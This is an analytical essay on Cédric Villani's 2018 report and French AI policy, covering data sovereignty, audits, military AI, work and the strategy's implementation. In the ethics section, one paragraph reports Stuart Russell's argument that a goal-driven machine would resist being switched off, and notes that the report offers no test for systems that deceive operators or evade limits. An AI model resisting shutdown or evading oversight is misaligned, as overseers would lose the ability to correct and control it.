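# Cédric Villani's "For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence" and French AI strategy

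## The 2018 mission and its case for a sovereign, state-guided AI

*For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence* (2018), known as the Villani report, is a policy report that Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, wrote for the French government. It became the basis of France's first national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI), which President Emmanuel Macron presented in late March 2018. Its central claim, more political than technical, is that France and Europe will lose part of their independence if a few foreign companies design and run the AI systems they rely on, and that market forces alone will not prevent this.

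Villani, a former student of the École normale supérieure, won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in 2010. He taught at the University of Lyon and directed the Institut Henri Poincaré, a mathematics institute in Paris, from 2009 to 2017. That year voters in the Essonne, south of Paris, elected him to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. He sat there until 2022 and became vice-president of OPECST, the parliamentary office that assesses scientific and technological choices. He came to AI late, and admits in the report's foreword that in the 1990s he deeply underestimated it, as many of his peers did. He was later surprised to see AI papers citing his research on optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to move a mass from one arrangement to another.

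### The mission

Prime Minister Édouard Philippe commissioned the work, which ran from 8 September 2017 to 8 March 2018. The title page lists a team of six (seven according to the foreword): a computer scientist from the research institute Inria, an engineer from the defence procurement agency, and four staff of the French Digital Council, a government advisory body. The team started from existing studies, including the previous government's *France IA* report, a March 2017 report by Claude de Ganay and Dominique Gillot for OPECST, the parliamentary office for science and technology assessment, and work on the ethics of algorithms by the CNIL, the French data protection authority.

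Villani gave parliament an interim account on 7 December 2017. By then about 600 people were in contact with the mission, and the team had heard some 250 of them, mostly at round tables, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 8* (2017). The association Parlement & Citoyens opened an online platform for the public, which Villani told his colleagues would be worth having even if only one contribution in ten raised a useful point. The team also travelled to Palo Alto, Beijing, Berlin, Regensburg, London, Zürich, Bologna, Lisbon, Tel Aviv and Haifa. The French edition (Villani, 2018) lists the people heard, including Yann LeCun of Facebook, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, staff of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, trade unionists, Amnesty International and the chief rabbi of France. The list is broad, but many of the start-ups, research bodies and agencies on it stood to gain from the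 public support that Villani went on to recommend.

The report has six parts, on data and economic policy, research, employment, ecology, ethics, and inclusion and diversity. The French edition adds chapters on education, health, agriculture, transport, and defence and security.

### What "meaningful" means

The French title, *Donner un sens à l'intelligence artificielle*, plays on several meanings of *sens*. Villani told parliament on 5 April 2018 that he meant giving public action a direction, giving meaning to developments that can look obscure, and explaining the subject to non-experts (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 14*, 2018).

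In the introduction, Villani defines meaningful AI as AI that "is not an end in itself". He wants citizens to debate and choose its purposes. Work with machines should leave people more capable, not more alienated. AI must not deepen inequality, and should reduce it where possible. A digital society should also not be governed by black boxes, which are systems whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose inner workings nobody quite understands.

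These conditions describe a policy, not a property of software. Deciding whether a translation program is meaningful in this sense requires knowing who deployed it, for what purpose and to whose benefit, so the term is of little use as a technical standard. It does explain why industrial policy fills the longest part of the report, because a country that wants to choose the purposes of a technology needs some influence over the people who build it.

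### Why machine learning needs data

Villani declined to define AI precisely, which he described to parliament as a disparate set of techniques that produce elaborate results. The report's economic argument depends on one family of these techniques, machine learning. In machine learning, a person writes a procedure that extracts rules from examples, rather than writing the rules directly as in conventional programming.

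The Villani mission's *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2018), a short explainer for the public, uses the example of telling cats from dogs. Nobody can write a rule that covers every breed and every blurred photograph, so a learning system instead uses adjustable numbers called parameters. In the learning phase, the system processes perhaps a million labelled pictures, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce errors. In the inference phase, the system applies those parameters to new pictures. This is supervised learning. In unsupervised learning, a system searches for structure in unlabelled data, and in reinforcement learning, it improves through trial, error and reward. Deep learning stacks simple units called neurons in layers. In face recognition, the early layers respond to edges and corners, and later ones to lips and eyes.

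The supply of examples therefore limits what a system can do. Machine translation from French into English works better than from French into Thai because far fewer texts exist in both French and Thai. Labelling is also slow and expensive, so a company that already owns large, well-ordered data sets has an advantage that a newcomer cannot quickly match.

Some AI problems depend on data more than others, as Villani pointed out in the December session of the Assemblée nationale. The first version of AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best go players, learned from human games before exploring moves of its own. The second version used no human games and decisively beat the first. A computer can simulate a game of go and score the result, but it cannot determine by simulation whether a patient will die, and the variety of roads and drivers poses a similar problem in transport. The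 premise that AI needs data is thus strongest in health and transport, two of the sectors that Villani wanted the state to favour.

### From data to sovereignty

Digital sovereignty is the ability of a state, or of the EU, to control its data and digital systems without depending on foreign companies or governments. Villani argues that Europe is losing it because foreign companies hold the data. He names the American companies Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft, and the Chinese companies Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi. He reports that the major American platforms received almost 80% of visits to the 25 most popular websites in France over one month, while Russia and China kept most of their users' data at home.

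Villani argues that it matters who owns a successful service because the countries that lead in AI will take much of the value of the industries it transforms and will also control the systems themselves. He cites the French education ministry's agreement with Microsoft and the domestic intelligence service's use of software from Palantir, an American company with links to the CIA. In the second case, a core function of the state relies on foreign software. A country in that position may have to accept conditions set elsewhere or do without the technology.

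Villani does not expect competition to repair this. Platforms grow by attracting outside developers and users, whose activity makes them more attractive still, so the leaders become hard to challenge. Other companies mostly keep their data to themselves. In a 2017 EU-funded study, around 90% of the businesses questioned did not share data with other businesses. A company that has years of records but does not know whom to ask tends to approach a famous international supplier, even where a smaller firm could do the job better or more cheaply. The supplier offers advice, design and development in exchange for the data. Villani concludes that the state and the EU must organise the sharing of data and direct support to chosen sectors. In April 2018 he told the Assemblée nationale that sharing in those sectors would not happen without a public push.

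The last step of the argument is the weakest, because a market can fail without the state doing any better. Villani provides much of the evidence for this himself, describing administrations that keep their data in silos, lack the structures to use AI and avoid risky purchases. He also writes that the state should lay foundations without steering innovation, which fits poorly with his list of four priority sectors. His best defence is that public bodies would set goals, such as the early detection of disease, and let competitors choose the technology. They would also compel disclosure or suspend rules, which no company can do.

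At the December 2017 session, before Villani chose an independent role for Europe in his report, Gillot suggested that the rise of Chinese companies might be a reason to move closer to American ones. According to the minutes of the Assemblée nationale, Villani replied that Europe could join a grand alliance or play an independent role, and that the question was political as well as scientific.

### The remedies

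The data policy has to reduce the dominance of the large platforms without giving them even more data. Villani proposes data commons, in which a community jointly decides how data is used and governed. The policy would rely mainly on incentives. Because companies fear exposing themselves to rivals, the state would act as a trusted third party between them, connecting data holders with start-ups and supplying standard contracts.

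Villani proposed deciding case by case when to compel the opening of private data. French law already provided for opening certain data held by public-service concession holders and by gas and electricity network operators. He wanted to go further with data of public interest, such as footage from motorway cameras or readings from household electricity meters, and to open it either to public authorities alone or to everyone. He rejected a general duty to open private data, and shared the concern, raised in a 2015 review for the government, that the internet giants would profit most. That concern applies to the whole programme, since open data most helps those who have the engineers and computers to exploit it.

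Data portability offers another route. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to receive the personal data they have provided to a service. Villani imagined citizens retrieving this data and donating it, much as they give blood. A mayor, for example, might ask residents for their travel records to improve traffic. This would put no new burden on companies, but donors would not be a cross-section of the population. Villani cites an estimate that 12 million French people struggle with common administrative procedures. These people are unlikely to be among the first to export their data, so a traffic model built on donations would represent them least well.

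To avoid spreading money too thinly, Villani selected four sectors, namely health, transport, the environment and defence. Each had to promise large economic and public benefits, have capable public and private organisations in place, and offer some "initial fuel", such as data or expertise, that people could use soon. Each also had to need state involvement, which excluded banking and insurance, where private companies were already moving ahead and did not want it.

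Every priority sector would receive a shared platform with data, software and computing power, and with different access rights for researchers, companies and public bodies. Innovation sandboxes would accompany the platforms, temporarily easing rules so that developers could test a technology in real conditions under supervision. Applicants would submit a single file, which would be approved automatically if the regulator did not answer within three months. That deadline would protect start-ups from delay, but an understaffed regulator could approve a risky trial by failing to read the file in time.

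Villani wanted public purchasing to supply the customers. He put public purchases of all kinds at €71.5 billion a year and noted that some estimates reach €200 billion. The main obstacles he found were that officials feared personal liability if an untried product failed, and that European rules generally barred them from favouring European suppliers, whereas the United States had its Buy American Act. He recommended protecting officials who take reasonable risks, making more use of the existing exceptions for research and defence, and negotiating a right to prefer European suppliers where competition is plainly unbalanced.

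### Transport as a worked example

Villani thought transport was the priority sector best suited to action at European level from the start, because national rules differ too much in health, defence and energy. According to the French edition, the sector accounts for €548 billion of value added and 11 million jobs in the EU. France and Germany had large carmakers, and Italy was strong in robotics.

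Driverless cars illustrate the case for sharing data. A manufacturer needs a year of driving records to cover the weather, and scenes from Paris do little to prepare a car for Mumbai. Villani cites a reliability target of one serious malfunction per hundred million hours, which even the American leaders were far from meeting in 2018. He argues that no single company could foresee every situation. If manufacturers pooled at least some of their driving scenarios, each could test against a wider set. Pooling would also help them legally, because after an accident a manufacturer could show that it had validated the car by the state of the art rather than by a private test.

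The proposed platform would bring together carmakers, parts suppliers, road operators, telecom networks, AI companies and public authorities. Its members would share data and investment and run trials in sandboxes, on the model of a Franco-German test site between Metz and Merzig. Villani also wanted France to adapt its traffic code ahead of international rules. From 2022 the revised code would allow cars whose driver need not watch the system but must be ready to take over, and from 2028 cars that need no driver in certain uses.

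Villani proposed awarding some of the money through prize competitions, an idea he took from DARPA, the American military research agency whose Grand Challenge spurred early work on driverless vehicles. If a public body intended to buy the result, the competition would be the first stage of the purchase. Under ordinary procedures, a company that had run a successful trial could have to compete again for the contract.

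The plan gives the company with the most driving data no good reason to join, since that company would contribute the most to a pool and learn the least from it. Villani praises La Fabrique des Mobilités, a European accelerator for transport projects, which gives access to its shared data only to those who contribute. This rule stops free riding, but it will not attract a company that can manage alone. Uber, his example of a large platform opening up, released some of its traffic data and kept control of the rest. Pooling is easiest where the state already holds the data or can require access, as with cameras on public stretches of motorway.

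### Was sector data Europe's opening?

Villani describes a war in two offensives. The large platforms had won the first, over personal data, but Europe could make its mark in the second, over data specific to each sector. He bases this on a view of AI as a collection of specialised tools, writing that it has no standard approach and that its development depends on the expertise and data of many separate sectors.

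Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, general-purpose models have instead dominated the field. A developer trains one model on an enormous range of text, code and images, and customers then use it in medicine, law, engineering and administration. Much of the training consists of predicting the next piece of a text, which requires no human labels. The Villani mission saw this possibility, and its explainer notes that success in unsupervised learning would make AI less dependent on costly labelled data. But the mission did not conclude that, once labels matter less, the advantage passes to whoever can afford to train on the most material, and computing power becomes the scarce resource.

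Villani recognised the importance of computing power in 2018 but underestimated how much AI would need. He explained that the hardware available for training governs its speed and performance, and that graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel, had made deep learning practical. He also warned that Europe had neither the technology nor the factories to compete with Asia in advanced processors and memory. However, he expected jobs needing thousands of GPUs to remain rare and thought dozens would be enough for most applications. By 2025 the largest training runs were using tens of thousands at once. Few organisations need to train such models, so he was right about the typical user. But those few supply everyone else, which is the kind of dependence he feared.

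His proposals for hardware were modest relative to the problem. They included a supercomputer for researchers, a European cloud service, and support for new energy-saving chip designs modelled on the brain. He saw only the French company OVH as a credible international contender in cloud services. He also asked how much autonomy was worth pursuing in an industry where Europe would struggle to catch up. He had sounded firmer in December 2017, when he told the Assemblée nationale that Europe trailed North America by several tens of billions of euros in infrastructure investment and would stay dependent unless it mastered the whole chain.

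Villani's emphasis on sector data has a good defence. General-purpose models learn mainly from what their makers can collect, which largely excludes hospital records, factory measurements and driving logs. A hospital that adapts or tests a model still needs reliable local data. Villani also noted that small data sets can give significant results when combined with suitable models, and strong general models make such combinations easier. Sector data therefore still gives Europe useful applications and bargaining power, but not independence, because the model and the processors that work on the data may be foreign. France faced the same issue over the hosting of the Health Data Hub, the health data platform it created after the report.

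### Would an earlier GDPR have slowed the platforms?

The GDPR took effect in May 2018, two months after the mission ended. Villani argues that if it had existed twenty years earlier, Facebook, Amazon and Google would probably not have entered the European market so easily. European companies could have developed competing services while those firms adapted to the rules.

Several of Villani's own observations count against the claim that the GDPR would have sheltered young European companies from their American rivals. He notes that France and other countries had regulated data processing for forty years. The American platforms rose during that time anyway. The GDPR also binds every company that handles Europeans' data, including European start-ups, which can't spread the cost of compliance over millions of customers as a large company can. Villani acknowledges this difficulty, warning that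 fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover leave innovators uncertain and asking regulators to answer their questions within three months. American companies could also have grown in their home market first and entered Europe once they could afford to comply. And Villani attributes Russia's and China's success in keeping their users' data to trade policy, public purchasing and direct state support, not to privacy law.

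In his defence, the older laws carried no comparable penalties, so their failure to restrain the platforms proves little about a law with heavy fines and worldwide reach. Portability might also have made it easier to leave a dominant service, though the effect would have varied by service. A shopper can take a purchase history to another store, but someone who leaves a social network with their old messages does not bring their friends along. It is plausible that such a law would have slowed some platforms, but much less plausible that it would have produced a European Google.

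Villani made a better argument for the regulation in April 2018, when he told the Assemblée nationale that protection creates trust, and that once people trust the system, the state can encourage them to share their data. On this view, strict privacy rules and data pooling support each other, provided that patients, drivers and companies do become more willing to share when the law protects them.

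## Ethics, weapons, work, ecology and inclusion in the report

### Everyday algorithms before existential threats

Villani's concern for public trust also shaped which risks he addressed. The ethics part of the report covers algorithms that people already encountered every day, often without noticing, in news feeds, job advertisements and credit decisions. Villani feared that if the state was slow to act against discrimination by these systems, public distrust would hold back AI and its benefits. He set aside AI's "existential threats" to humanity as purely speculative.

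The choice was partly practical, because a regulator in 2018 could examine a credit-scoring program but not a superhuman machine. Villani also distrusted the source of the larger fears. He grouped the "myth of Singularity", the idea that machines will improve themselves beyond human control, with other stories promoted by leading figures in the AI industry, and linked them to a Californian belief that technology can develop in only one way. In April 2018 he told the Assemblée nationale he was worried that people would thoughtlessly put themselves in chains or fight each other with new weapons, not that a conscious AI would plan to destroy humanity.

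That reply does not address the usual form of the objection. Stuart Russell, whom the mission heard, has long argued that a machine can be dangerous without consciousness or ill will if it pursues a badly specified goal with enough skill. Such a machine will tend to resist being switched off, because it cannot reach its goal once it is off. The report does not propose any way to test whether a system deceives its operators or evades their limits. Villani was right that the systems of 2018 were narrow. But he treated uncertainty about jobs as a reason to set up a permanent forecasting body, and he could easily have applied the same reasoning to more capable machines.

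### Explaining a decision and auditing a system

Villani proposed explanations and audits as remedies for black boxes. If a conventional program refuses a loan because the applicant earns less than a fixed sum per month, the bank can point to that rule. A deep neural network may instead use millions of parameters that nobody wrote by hand. Explaining its refusal means telling the applicant which facts in the file counted most and, ideally, what change would have reversed the result. In an algorithm audit, someone other than the system's maker examines the whole system. The auditor might submit thousands of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the answers, which doesn't require understanding the parameters.

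A bank could explain each loan refusal accurately and still discriminate. It might tell each woman it refuses that gaps in her employment counted against her, but only an audit comparing many files would reveal that the system penalises maternity leave. That audit would not tell any one applicant how to get a loan.

To make AI decisions easier to explain, Villani wanted France to follow a programme that DARPA had launched in August 2016. It funded 13 projects on more understandable models, clearer user interfaces, and the psychology of what people accept as an explanation. One university received €5.2 million over three years. Villani also argued that society should not accept unexplained decisions on credit, employment, housing, justice or health. But the models that were easiest to explain generally performed worse than deep learning. A lender might also give a plausible explanation that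 does not match what the network computed.

Villani proposed a body of certified public experts to audit algorithms and databases. Courts and independent authorities could call on them, as could the Defender of Rights, the French official who handles discrimination complaints. Certification matters because courts often cannot accept outside observations as proof, and companies will not show trade secrets to just anyone. Villani also wanted support for associations and journalists who run their own tests. His model was ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom with five full-time technical experts, a team that few French organisations could match.

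Villani's proposal does not say which measure of fairness an auditor should use. In 2016 ProPublica found that COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk about twice as often as white ones. The maker replied that a high score was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims can be true. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in one group would reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. A program catches 60% of the future reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. It then flags 50 people in the first group, 20 of them wrongly, which is 40% of those who would not have reoffended. In the second group it flags 20 people, 8 of them wrongly, or 10%. When reoffending rates differ, an imperfect program cannot make the reliability of its flags, the rate of wrong flags and the rate of missed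 reoffenders all equal across groups, so an auditor has to choose which to use as the measure of fairness.

In their slides *Un bref aperçu du rapport Villani 2018*, Toulouse researchers Besse, Garivier and colleagues (2018) asked whether the ethics part ignored existing work on fair learning and on disparate impact, which occurs when an apparently neutral rule harms one group more than another. The criticism is partly fair. Villani cites a leading article on disparate impact, by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, but only in the part on inclusion, and he makes little use of technical research on measuring and correcting bias.

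### Duties for designers and an ethics committee

Audits mostly find harm after it has happened, so Villani also wanted designers to look for it in advance. The GDPR already required some organisations to assess how their data processing affected privacy. He proposed a similar discrimination impact assessment, with free software to help small companies complete it. Developers would do the assessment themselves and have to show it to inspectors on request. This is cheaper than prior authorisation, but it relies on companies to report their own faults, so it would work best alongside the audits.

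Villani proposed that engineering students study ethics as part of their degrees. He wanted them to practise on questions that the law leaves open, not to take lessons in good behaviour or company rules. One such question is whether the programmer of a recommendation system should expose users to opposing views. Law students could take computer science as a second subject.

Villani also saw a gap in data protection law, which protects individuals. Police can use statistics about a neighbourhood to send more patrols there, and delivery companies can use them to send fewer drivers, without using anyone's personal data. He therefore called for collective rights over data, but his one concrete proposal was narrower. French associations could already bring group lawsuits to stop data protection violations, and he wanted victims to receive compensation through these lawsuits as well.

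The last proposal was an independent ethics committee for digital technology and AI, modelled on the committee that has advised France on health and life sciences since 1983. Ministers, the presidents of the two houses of parliament and universities could refer questions to it. The French text, published by the government information site Vie publique, says that citizens might also do so, while the English translation refers instead to "public consultations". The committee would also take a long view, so it could consider some of the risks that the report left out. In December 2019 the existing bioethics committee set up a pilot at the prime minister's request. The pilot published opinions on subjects including driverless vehicles, chatbots and generative AI. A government decree created a permanent committee in May 2024.

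Several of these ideas resemble duties in the EU's AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024 and is applying in stages.

| Villani's proposal | Nearest duty in the AI Act | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination impact assessment | Public bodies and some banks and insurers must assess effects on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system | The duty covers more rights, but falls on users of the system, not its makers |
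| Explanations of important decisions | People can ask for an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems | The Act does not forbid models that are hard to explain |
| Audits by certified public experts | Authorities can demand documents and, in some cases, have a system tested | Many makers of high-risk systems check their own compliance first |

The resemblance does not prove influence, since the European Commission had its own expert group and anyone who started from the GDPR was likely to think of impact assessments. Besse and colleagues quote a warning from Antoine Petit, head of the national research centre CNRS, that France should not become a specialist in AI ethics while the United States and China did business. Villani would answer that people do not adopt systems they distrust. That is plausible for hospitals and banks, but the success of American platforms suggests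 that consumers are less demanding.

### Military AI and autonomous weapons

Defence was one of the four sectors Villani wanted the state to favour, so he had to reconcile support for military AI with limits on its use. The defence chapter, which appears only in the French text on Vie publique, says there were too few staff to read the data. They could process at most about 20% of it, and Villani expected that share to fall below 2%. AI could search video, detect unfamiliar cyberattacks, clear mines and spare investigators from watching footage of torture. He proposed giving companies controlled access to operational data and studying ways to declassify some of it automatically. He also asked the state to weigh each gain against the risk of mass surveillance.

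IRIS's *Villani's Report* (2018), an analysis from a French think tank on international affairs, judged these plans almost perfectly in line with American and Chinese strategy, especially in bringing civilian and military research together. The reason for combining them was that civilian companies now led in AI, whereas military research had once supplied the civilian economy.

A lethal autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack. France opened the international debate on such weapons in 2013, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and a group of government experts first met in late 2017. Villani told the Assemblée nationale that everyone agreed on banning killer robots but nobody knew how to define them. A broad definition would include missile defences that armies already use, and a narrow one might not include any weapons.

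To define autonomous weapons, Villani proposed a scale of autonomy like the one for driverless cars. Remotely operated systems, missile defences and torpedoes would fall below the threshold. According to Villani, the public mainly feared a machine that could adapt to any situation as a human would, which many experts thought was a long way off. But a drone does not need that ability to recognise a type of vehicle and attack it. Villani also warned that anyone with a grounding in AI could turn civilian software into a weapon, and he proposed an observatory to monitor the spread of such weapons. If they were already a danger in 2018, a definition based on human-like adaptability would have excluded them.

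France's principle was that humans remain responsible for lethal force and that AI assists them. Villani's discussion of courts and police supplies the best argument against relying on this principle. A judge will have to defend a decision to free a prisoner whom a program rates as dangerous, but not a decision to follow the program. An officer in combat faces the same pressure with less time. If the staff can read only 2% of the data, they also depend on software to select that 2%. The officer remains formally responsible but has little basis for disagreeing with the machine.

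In the UN talks, France has since defended a two-tier rule. The rule would ban weapons that operate entirely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate partly autonomous weapons, which France considers lawful under sufficient human control. France held this position going into 2026, when the experts were due to report to the convention's review conference. The rule lets France keep developing partly autonomous weapons but doesn't settle how much human control is sufficient. The AI Act doesn't settle this either, because it exempts systems built solely for military use.

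### Work and retraining

Villani told the Assemblée nationale that the part on employment was the vaguest in the report, because economists started from different assumptions and reached different conclusions. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford had estimated that 47% of American jobs were at risk of automation within two decades. The French government's Employment Advisory Council expected 10% of jobs to disappear and half to have much of their content automated. It considered a task easy to automate if a machine set the pace and the worker followed strict instructions, called someone else when a problem arose, and had little contact with the public. By these criteria, cleaners were the largest exposed group, with about 320,000 jobs.

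Generative AI has since made that ranking look doubtful, because it can write text and code but cannot clean an office. Villani did warn that no occupation was certain to be safe. He was less cautious about creativity, which he treated as a distinctly human skill that schools should rebuild their teaching around.

Villani's main idea, that most people would work with machines and that the terms were open to choice, holds up better. A system can take over routine tasks and leave a worker more room for judgement, or it can reduce the worker to following its instructions, as in some warehouses. Villani wanted unions, employers and researchers to develop an indicator of how well people and machines complement each other. He also proposed that companies negotiate over new technology in their compulsory talks with unions, and that a new law address jobs in which people only follow a machine's instructions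 or can communicate with colleagues only through a machine.

The report proposed a public laboratory for the transformation of work to connect forecasts with policy. France spent €32 billion a year on vocational training, yet studies of the future of work led to lively debates and few changes. The laboratory would identify threatened occupations each year and then run trials, such as having career advisers contact workers in those occupations instead of waiting for them to ask. Villani wanted to use part of a €15 billion training plan for this. The plan was meant mainly for the unemployed, but he thought people should start retraining while they still had a job.

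Villani then asked who should pay for retraining. French companies financed training in proportion to their payroll. He imagined a start-up with 50 employees selling self-driving software to a carmaker with tens of thousands. Software already made up 40% of a car's added value and might reach 70% in ten years. The start-up would take a growing share of the profit, while the carmaker would pay to retrain the workers. He was wary of a robot tax because it would discourage AI, would be hard to define, and could fall on the company that buys the software even if the seller keeps the gains. He instead suggested negotiations across the whole value chain, beginning with one or two trials, perhaps under the International Labour Organization. The diagnosis is convincing, but the start-up has no reason to agree to pay, and a foreign one could skip the talks.

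### AI's environmental costs and uses

Villani wanted AI to serve the environment without damaging it further. He cited a forecast from the Shift Project, a French think tank on energy and climate, that digital technology would use 20% of the world's electricity by 2030, or 50% in a pessimistic scenario. Hardware also needs metals that are hard to recycle. Known reserves of indium, for example, would last about 15 years.

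The electricity forecast was far too high. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, roughly 1.5% of world consumption. The forecast also covered networks and personal devices, but even several times the data-centre figure would fall well short of 20%. The forecast was also hard to reconcile with its own assumption that digital consumption would grow by 8.5% a year, which gives a fivefold increase over twenty years rather than the tenfold increase it predicted.

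Villani made a stronger case about the rebound effect, in which people respond to a more efficient technology by using more of it. DeepMind had used machine learning to make Google's data centres 15% more efficient, but people also use more computing when it costs less. He proposed a public tool for comparing the environmental impact of digital products, a label for green cloud services, and more reuse of waste heat. A bank's data centre east of Paris already supplied water at 55 °C to a nearby swimming centre. The AI Act now requires most developers of general-purpose models to document their energy consumption, but does not limit that consumption.

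The environmental uses he describes depend on data. The Tara Oceans expeditions, for example, had published more than 90 terabytes of DNA data and 30 terabytes of plankton images, which researchers could use to model marine life. Villani wanted the state to open its data on weather, farming, energy, waste and buildings to everyone, ideally before 2019. He also wanted to prevent foreign companies from using this data to take over markets such as home renovation, which conflicts with opening it to everyone. His wider data policy has the same conflict.

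### Women in computing and help with online services

On inclusion, Villani reports that women held 33% of jobs in the French digital sector, but only 12% when support functions were excluded. In 2016, they made up fewer than 10% of students in computer engineering schools. According to the French text on Vie publique, computing had the second-highest share of women graduates of any engineering field in 1983, at about 20%. Villani thought France could reverse this recent decline.

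Villani proposed that women should make up 40% of students in digital courses by 2020, and that institutions that reached the target quickly should receive a label or a grant. (The English edition gives 2020 in its summary and 2025 in the main text.) He cited two universities as evidence. The Norwegian University of Science and Technology raised the share of women in computer science from 6% to 38% in a year, and Carnegie Mellon raised it from 7% to 39% in five. But a single university can attract women who would otherwise have studied elsewhere, while a country has to persuade more girls to choose the subject at school, and two years was too short for that. France missed the target on either date. In 2025 the education ministry set a more modest target, that girls should make up 30% of students in scientific preparatory classes by 2030.

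Villani presented the report at a joint meeting of parliament's women's rights delegations and OPECST, alongside a report on women in science, according to minutes of the Assemblée nationale. He argued, among other things, that mixed teams would build less biased systems. Such teams may notice more problems, but by his account much of the bias comes from the data, which they would still have to correct.

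To reduce another form of exclusion, the report proposed digital mediation, meaning human help for people who struggle with online services. About 12% of users gave up on administrative procedures they found difficult, and 36% did so in dealings with the justice system. Villani wanted an AI assistant to explain the rules and fill in routine forms, so that civil servants could spend the time saved on people who needed them. Users would have the right to know whether they were talking to a machine and to ask for a person instead. The AI Act now generally requires that disclosure too. Each automated service would reserve part of its budget for human help. Without this reserve, an administration that automates to save money will be tempted to cut the staff the least confident users depend on.

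## What France carried out, and how it has been judged

### The speech and the money

President Macron presented the strategy at the Collège de France in Paris on 29 March 2018 and promised €1.5 billion of public money by 2022. He announced a network of AI institutes, a hub for health data, and an international panel of AI experts modelled on the IPCC, the UN's climate panel. *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), an evaluation by France's national audit court, the Cour des comptes, lists the speech's four main lines as research and higher education, open data, support for the economic sectors most affected, and ethics. None of the four was devoted to Villani's proposals on work, ecology or inclusion. Macron also left out Villani's proposal to double researchers' starting pay, and instead offered to let public researchers spend half their time in companies, up from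 a fifth.

The budget narrowed the strategy further. The court reconstructed the first phase, from 2018 to 2022, and compared what the state planned with what it committed.

| First-phase strand | Planned (€ million) | Committed (€ million, approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | 445 | 588 |
| Defence and security | 410 | 366 |
| Public administration and data | 154 | 204 |
| Economy | 390 | 114 |
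| Higher education, excluding doctorates | 128 | 0 |
| Total | 1,527 | 1,272 |

Funding for research rose by about a third, while support for the economy fell by 70% and the higher education strand disappeared. The government had assembled the money from existing programmes so it could start quickly. As a result, officials could not easily separate AI spending from general funding and had great difficulty giving the auditors consistent figures. The court could not establish any reliable figure for private contributions.

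### The 3IA institutes

France followed Villani most closely on research. He had proposed a few interdisciplinary institutes where AI specialists would work with doctors, engineers or lawyers. The institutes would have very little paperwork and could top up salaries, so that France could compete with the laboratories of the large platforms. The government kept his name for them, 3IA, and an international jury chose four in April 2019. They are now among nine "AI clusters", which receive €360 million in total.

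| Institute | Place | Research chairs in phase one | Public funding as a cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR[AI]RIE | Paris | 48 | €75 million |
| 3IA Côte d'Azur | Nice area | 47 | €20 million |
| MIAI | Grenoble | 31 | €70 million |
| ANITI | Toulouse | 24 | €20 million |

Inria estimates that in four years the institutes and their partners brought together more than 500 researchers, funded almost as many doctoral students and postdocs, and trained over 13,000 people a year. The Cour des comptes says that prioritizing research early kept France from falling behind.

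The freedom from paperwork did not come about. The institutes did not get properly under way until 2021. The government announced the cluster programme that November but committed the first money three years later, after cutting the budget from €450 million to €360 million and the duration from seven years to five. Any investment above €15 million needed the prime minister's approval, which took several months. The jury had given more weight to each project's merits than to the strength of the institution behind it, which may be why it turned down Paris-Saclay, one of the country's main scientific universities. Paris-Saclay later won a cluster.

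Pay also remained a problem. A 2020 research law guaranteed newly recruited permanent researchers at least twice the minimum wage, which fell far short of doubling their salaries. Only 8% of the 3IA chairs were international. The court reports that recruitment from abroad missed its goals, which some of those involved attributed partly to uncompetitive salaries. The clusters mostly fund temporary posts, so a university that wants to keep a course running must pay for permanent staff from elsewhere in its budget.

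Private co-funding exceeded the required 20% in almost every cluster. The backers include Facebook France at the Paris institute and Huawei at the Grenoble one. This funding is good evidence that companies value the research, but weaker evidence of independence from foreign platforms, which was Villani's reason for wanting the institutes.

### The Jean Zay supercomputer

Villani also asked for a supercomputer designed for AI research. The CNRS runs this supercomputer, Jean Zay, which opened in 2019 on the Paris-Saclay campus. It started at 16 petaflop/s, or 16 million billion calculations per second, when the American machine Summit had 200. Extensions brought it to 37 petaflop/s in 2022 and then to 126, the last one costing about €45 million. Researchers who publish their work openly can use it free of charge, and a team of engineers helps them adapt their programs. Even after the last extension,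 the Cour des comptes estimated demand at more than five times the available computing time.

BigScience, an international research project, used the Jean Zay supercomputer to train Bloom, a language model released in 2022 that the court considers comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3. But nobody turned Bloom into a product like ChatGPT. The court attributes this to the lack of strong project governance that could have brought in companies and enough money. Officials had also misjudged where the field was going. When they designed a €73 million research programme in late 2021, they consulted scientists widely, but generative AI did not emerge as a priority.

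A larger machine, Alice Recoque, is meant to perform more than one billion billion calculations per second. It has European co-funding and was due to be completed by the end of 2026. The armed forces already have their own machine, Asgard, which opened in September 2025 and cost €600 million, over ten times as much as Jean Zay's last extension.

### The Health Data Hub

The Health Data Hub is the closest France came to the shared sector platforms that Villani proposed. The state set it up in July 2019 to bring together health data on everyone treated in France and to give approved projects simpler, secure access. For example, a researcher could link a hospital stay to later prescriptions without negotiating with each data holder. The hub received about €80 million from the first phase of the strategy.

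The hub opened early, in April 2020, because of the pandemic, and stored its data on Microsoft's cloud. American law can oblige American companies to hand over data they hold on European servers. In October 2020 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, observed that the data could not lawfully leave the EU and that requests from American intelligence services could not be ruled out entirely. The court required special precautions but did not close the hub. The government then promised to move the data to a European host within two years, but missed that deadline.

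The consequences extended beyond the choice of supplier to the hub's access to data. In January 2022 the state stopped seeking the CNIL's permission for the hub to hold a copy of the main national health databases, because it expected a refusal. The hub therefore lacked the data that would have made it most useful. Each project needed its own approval and had to wait for the health insurance fund to extract the data, which could take more than six months.

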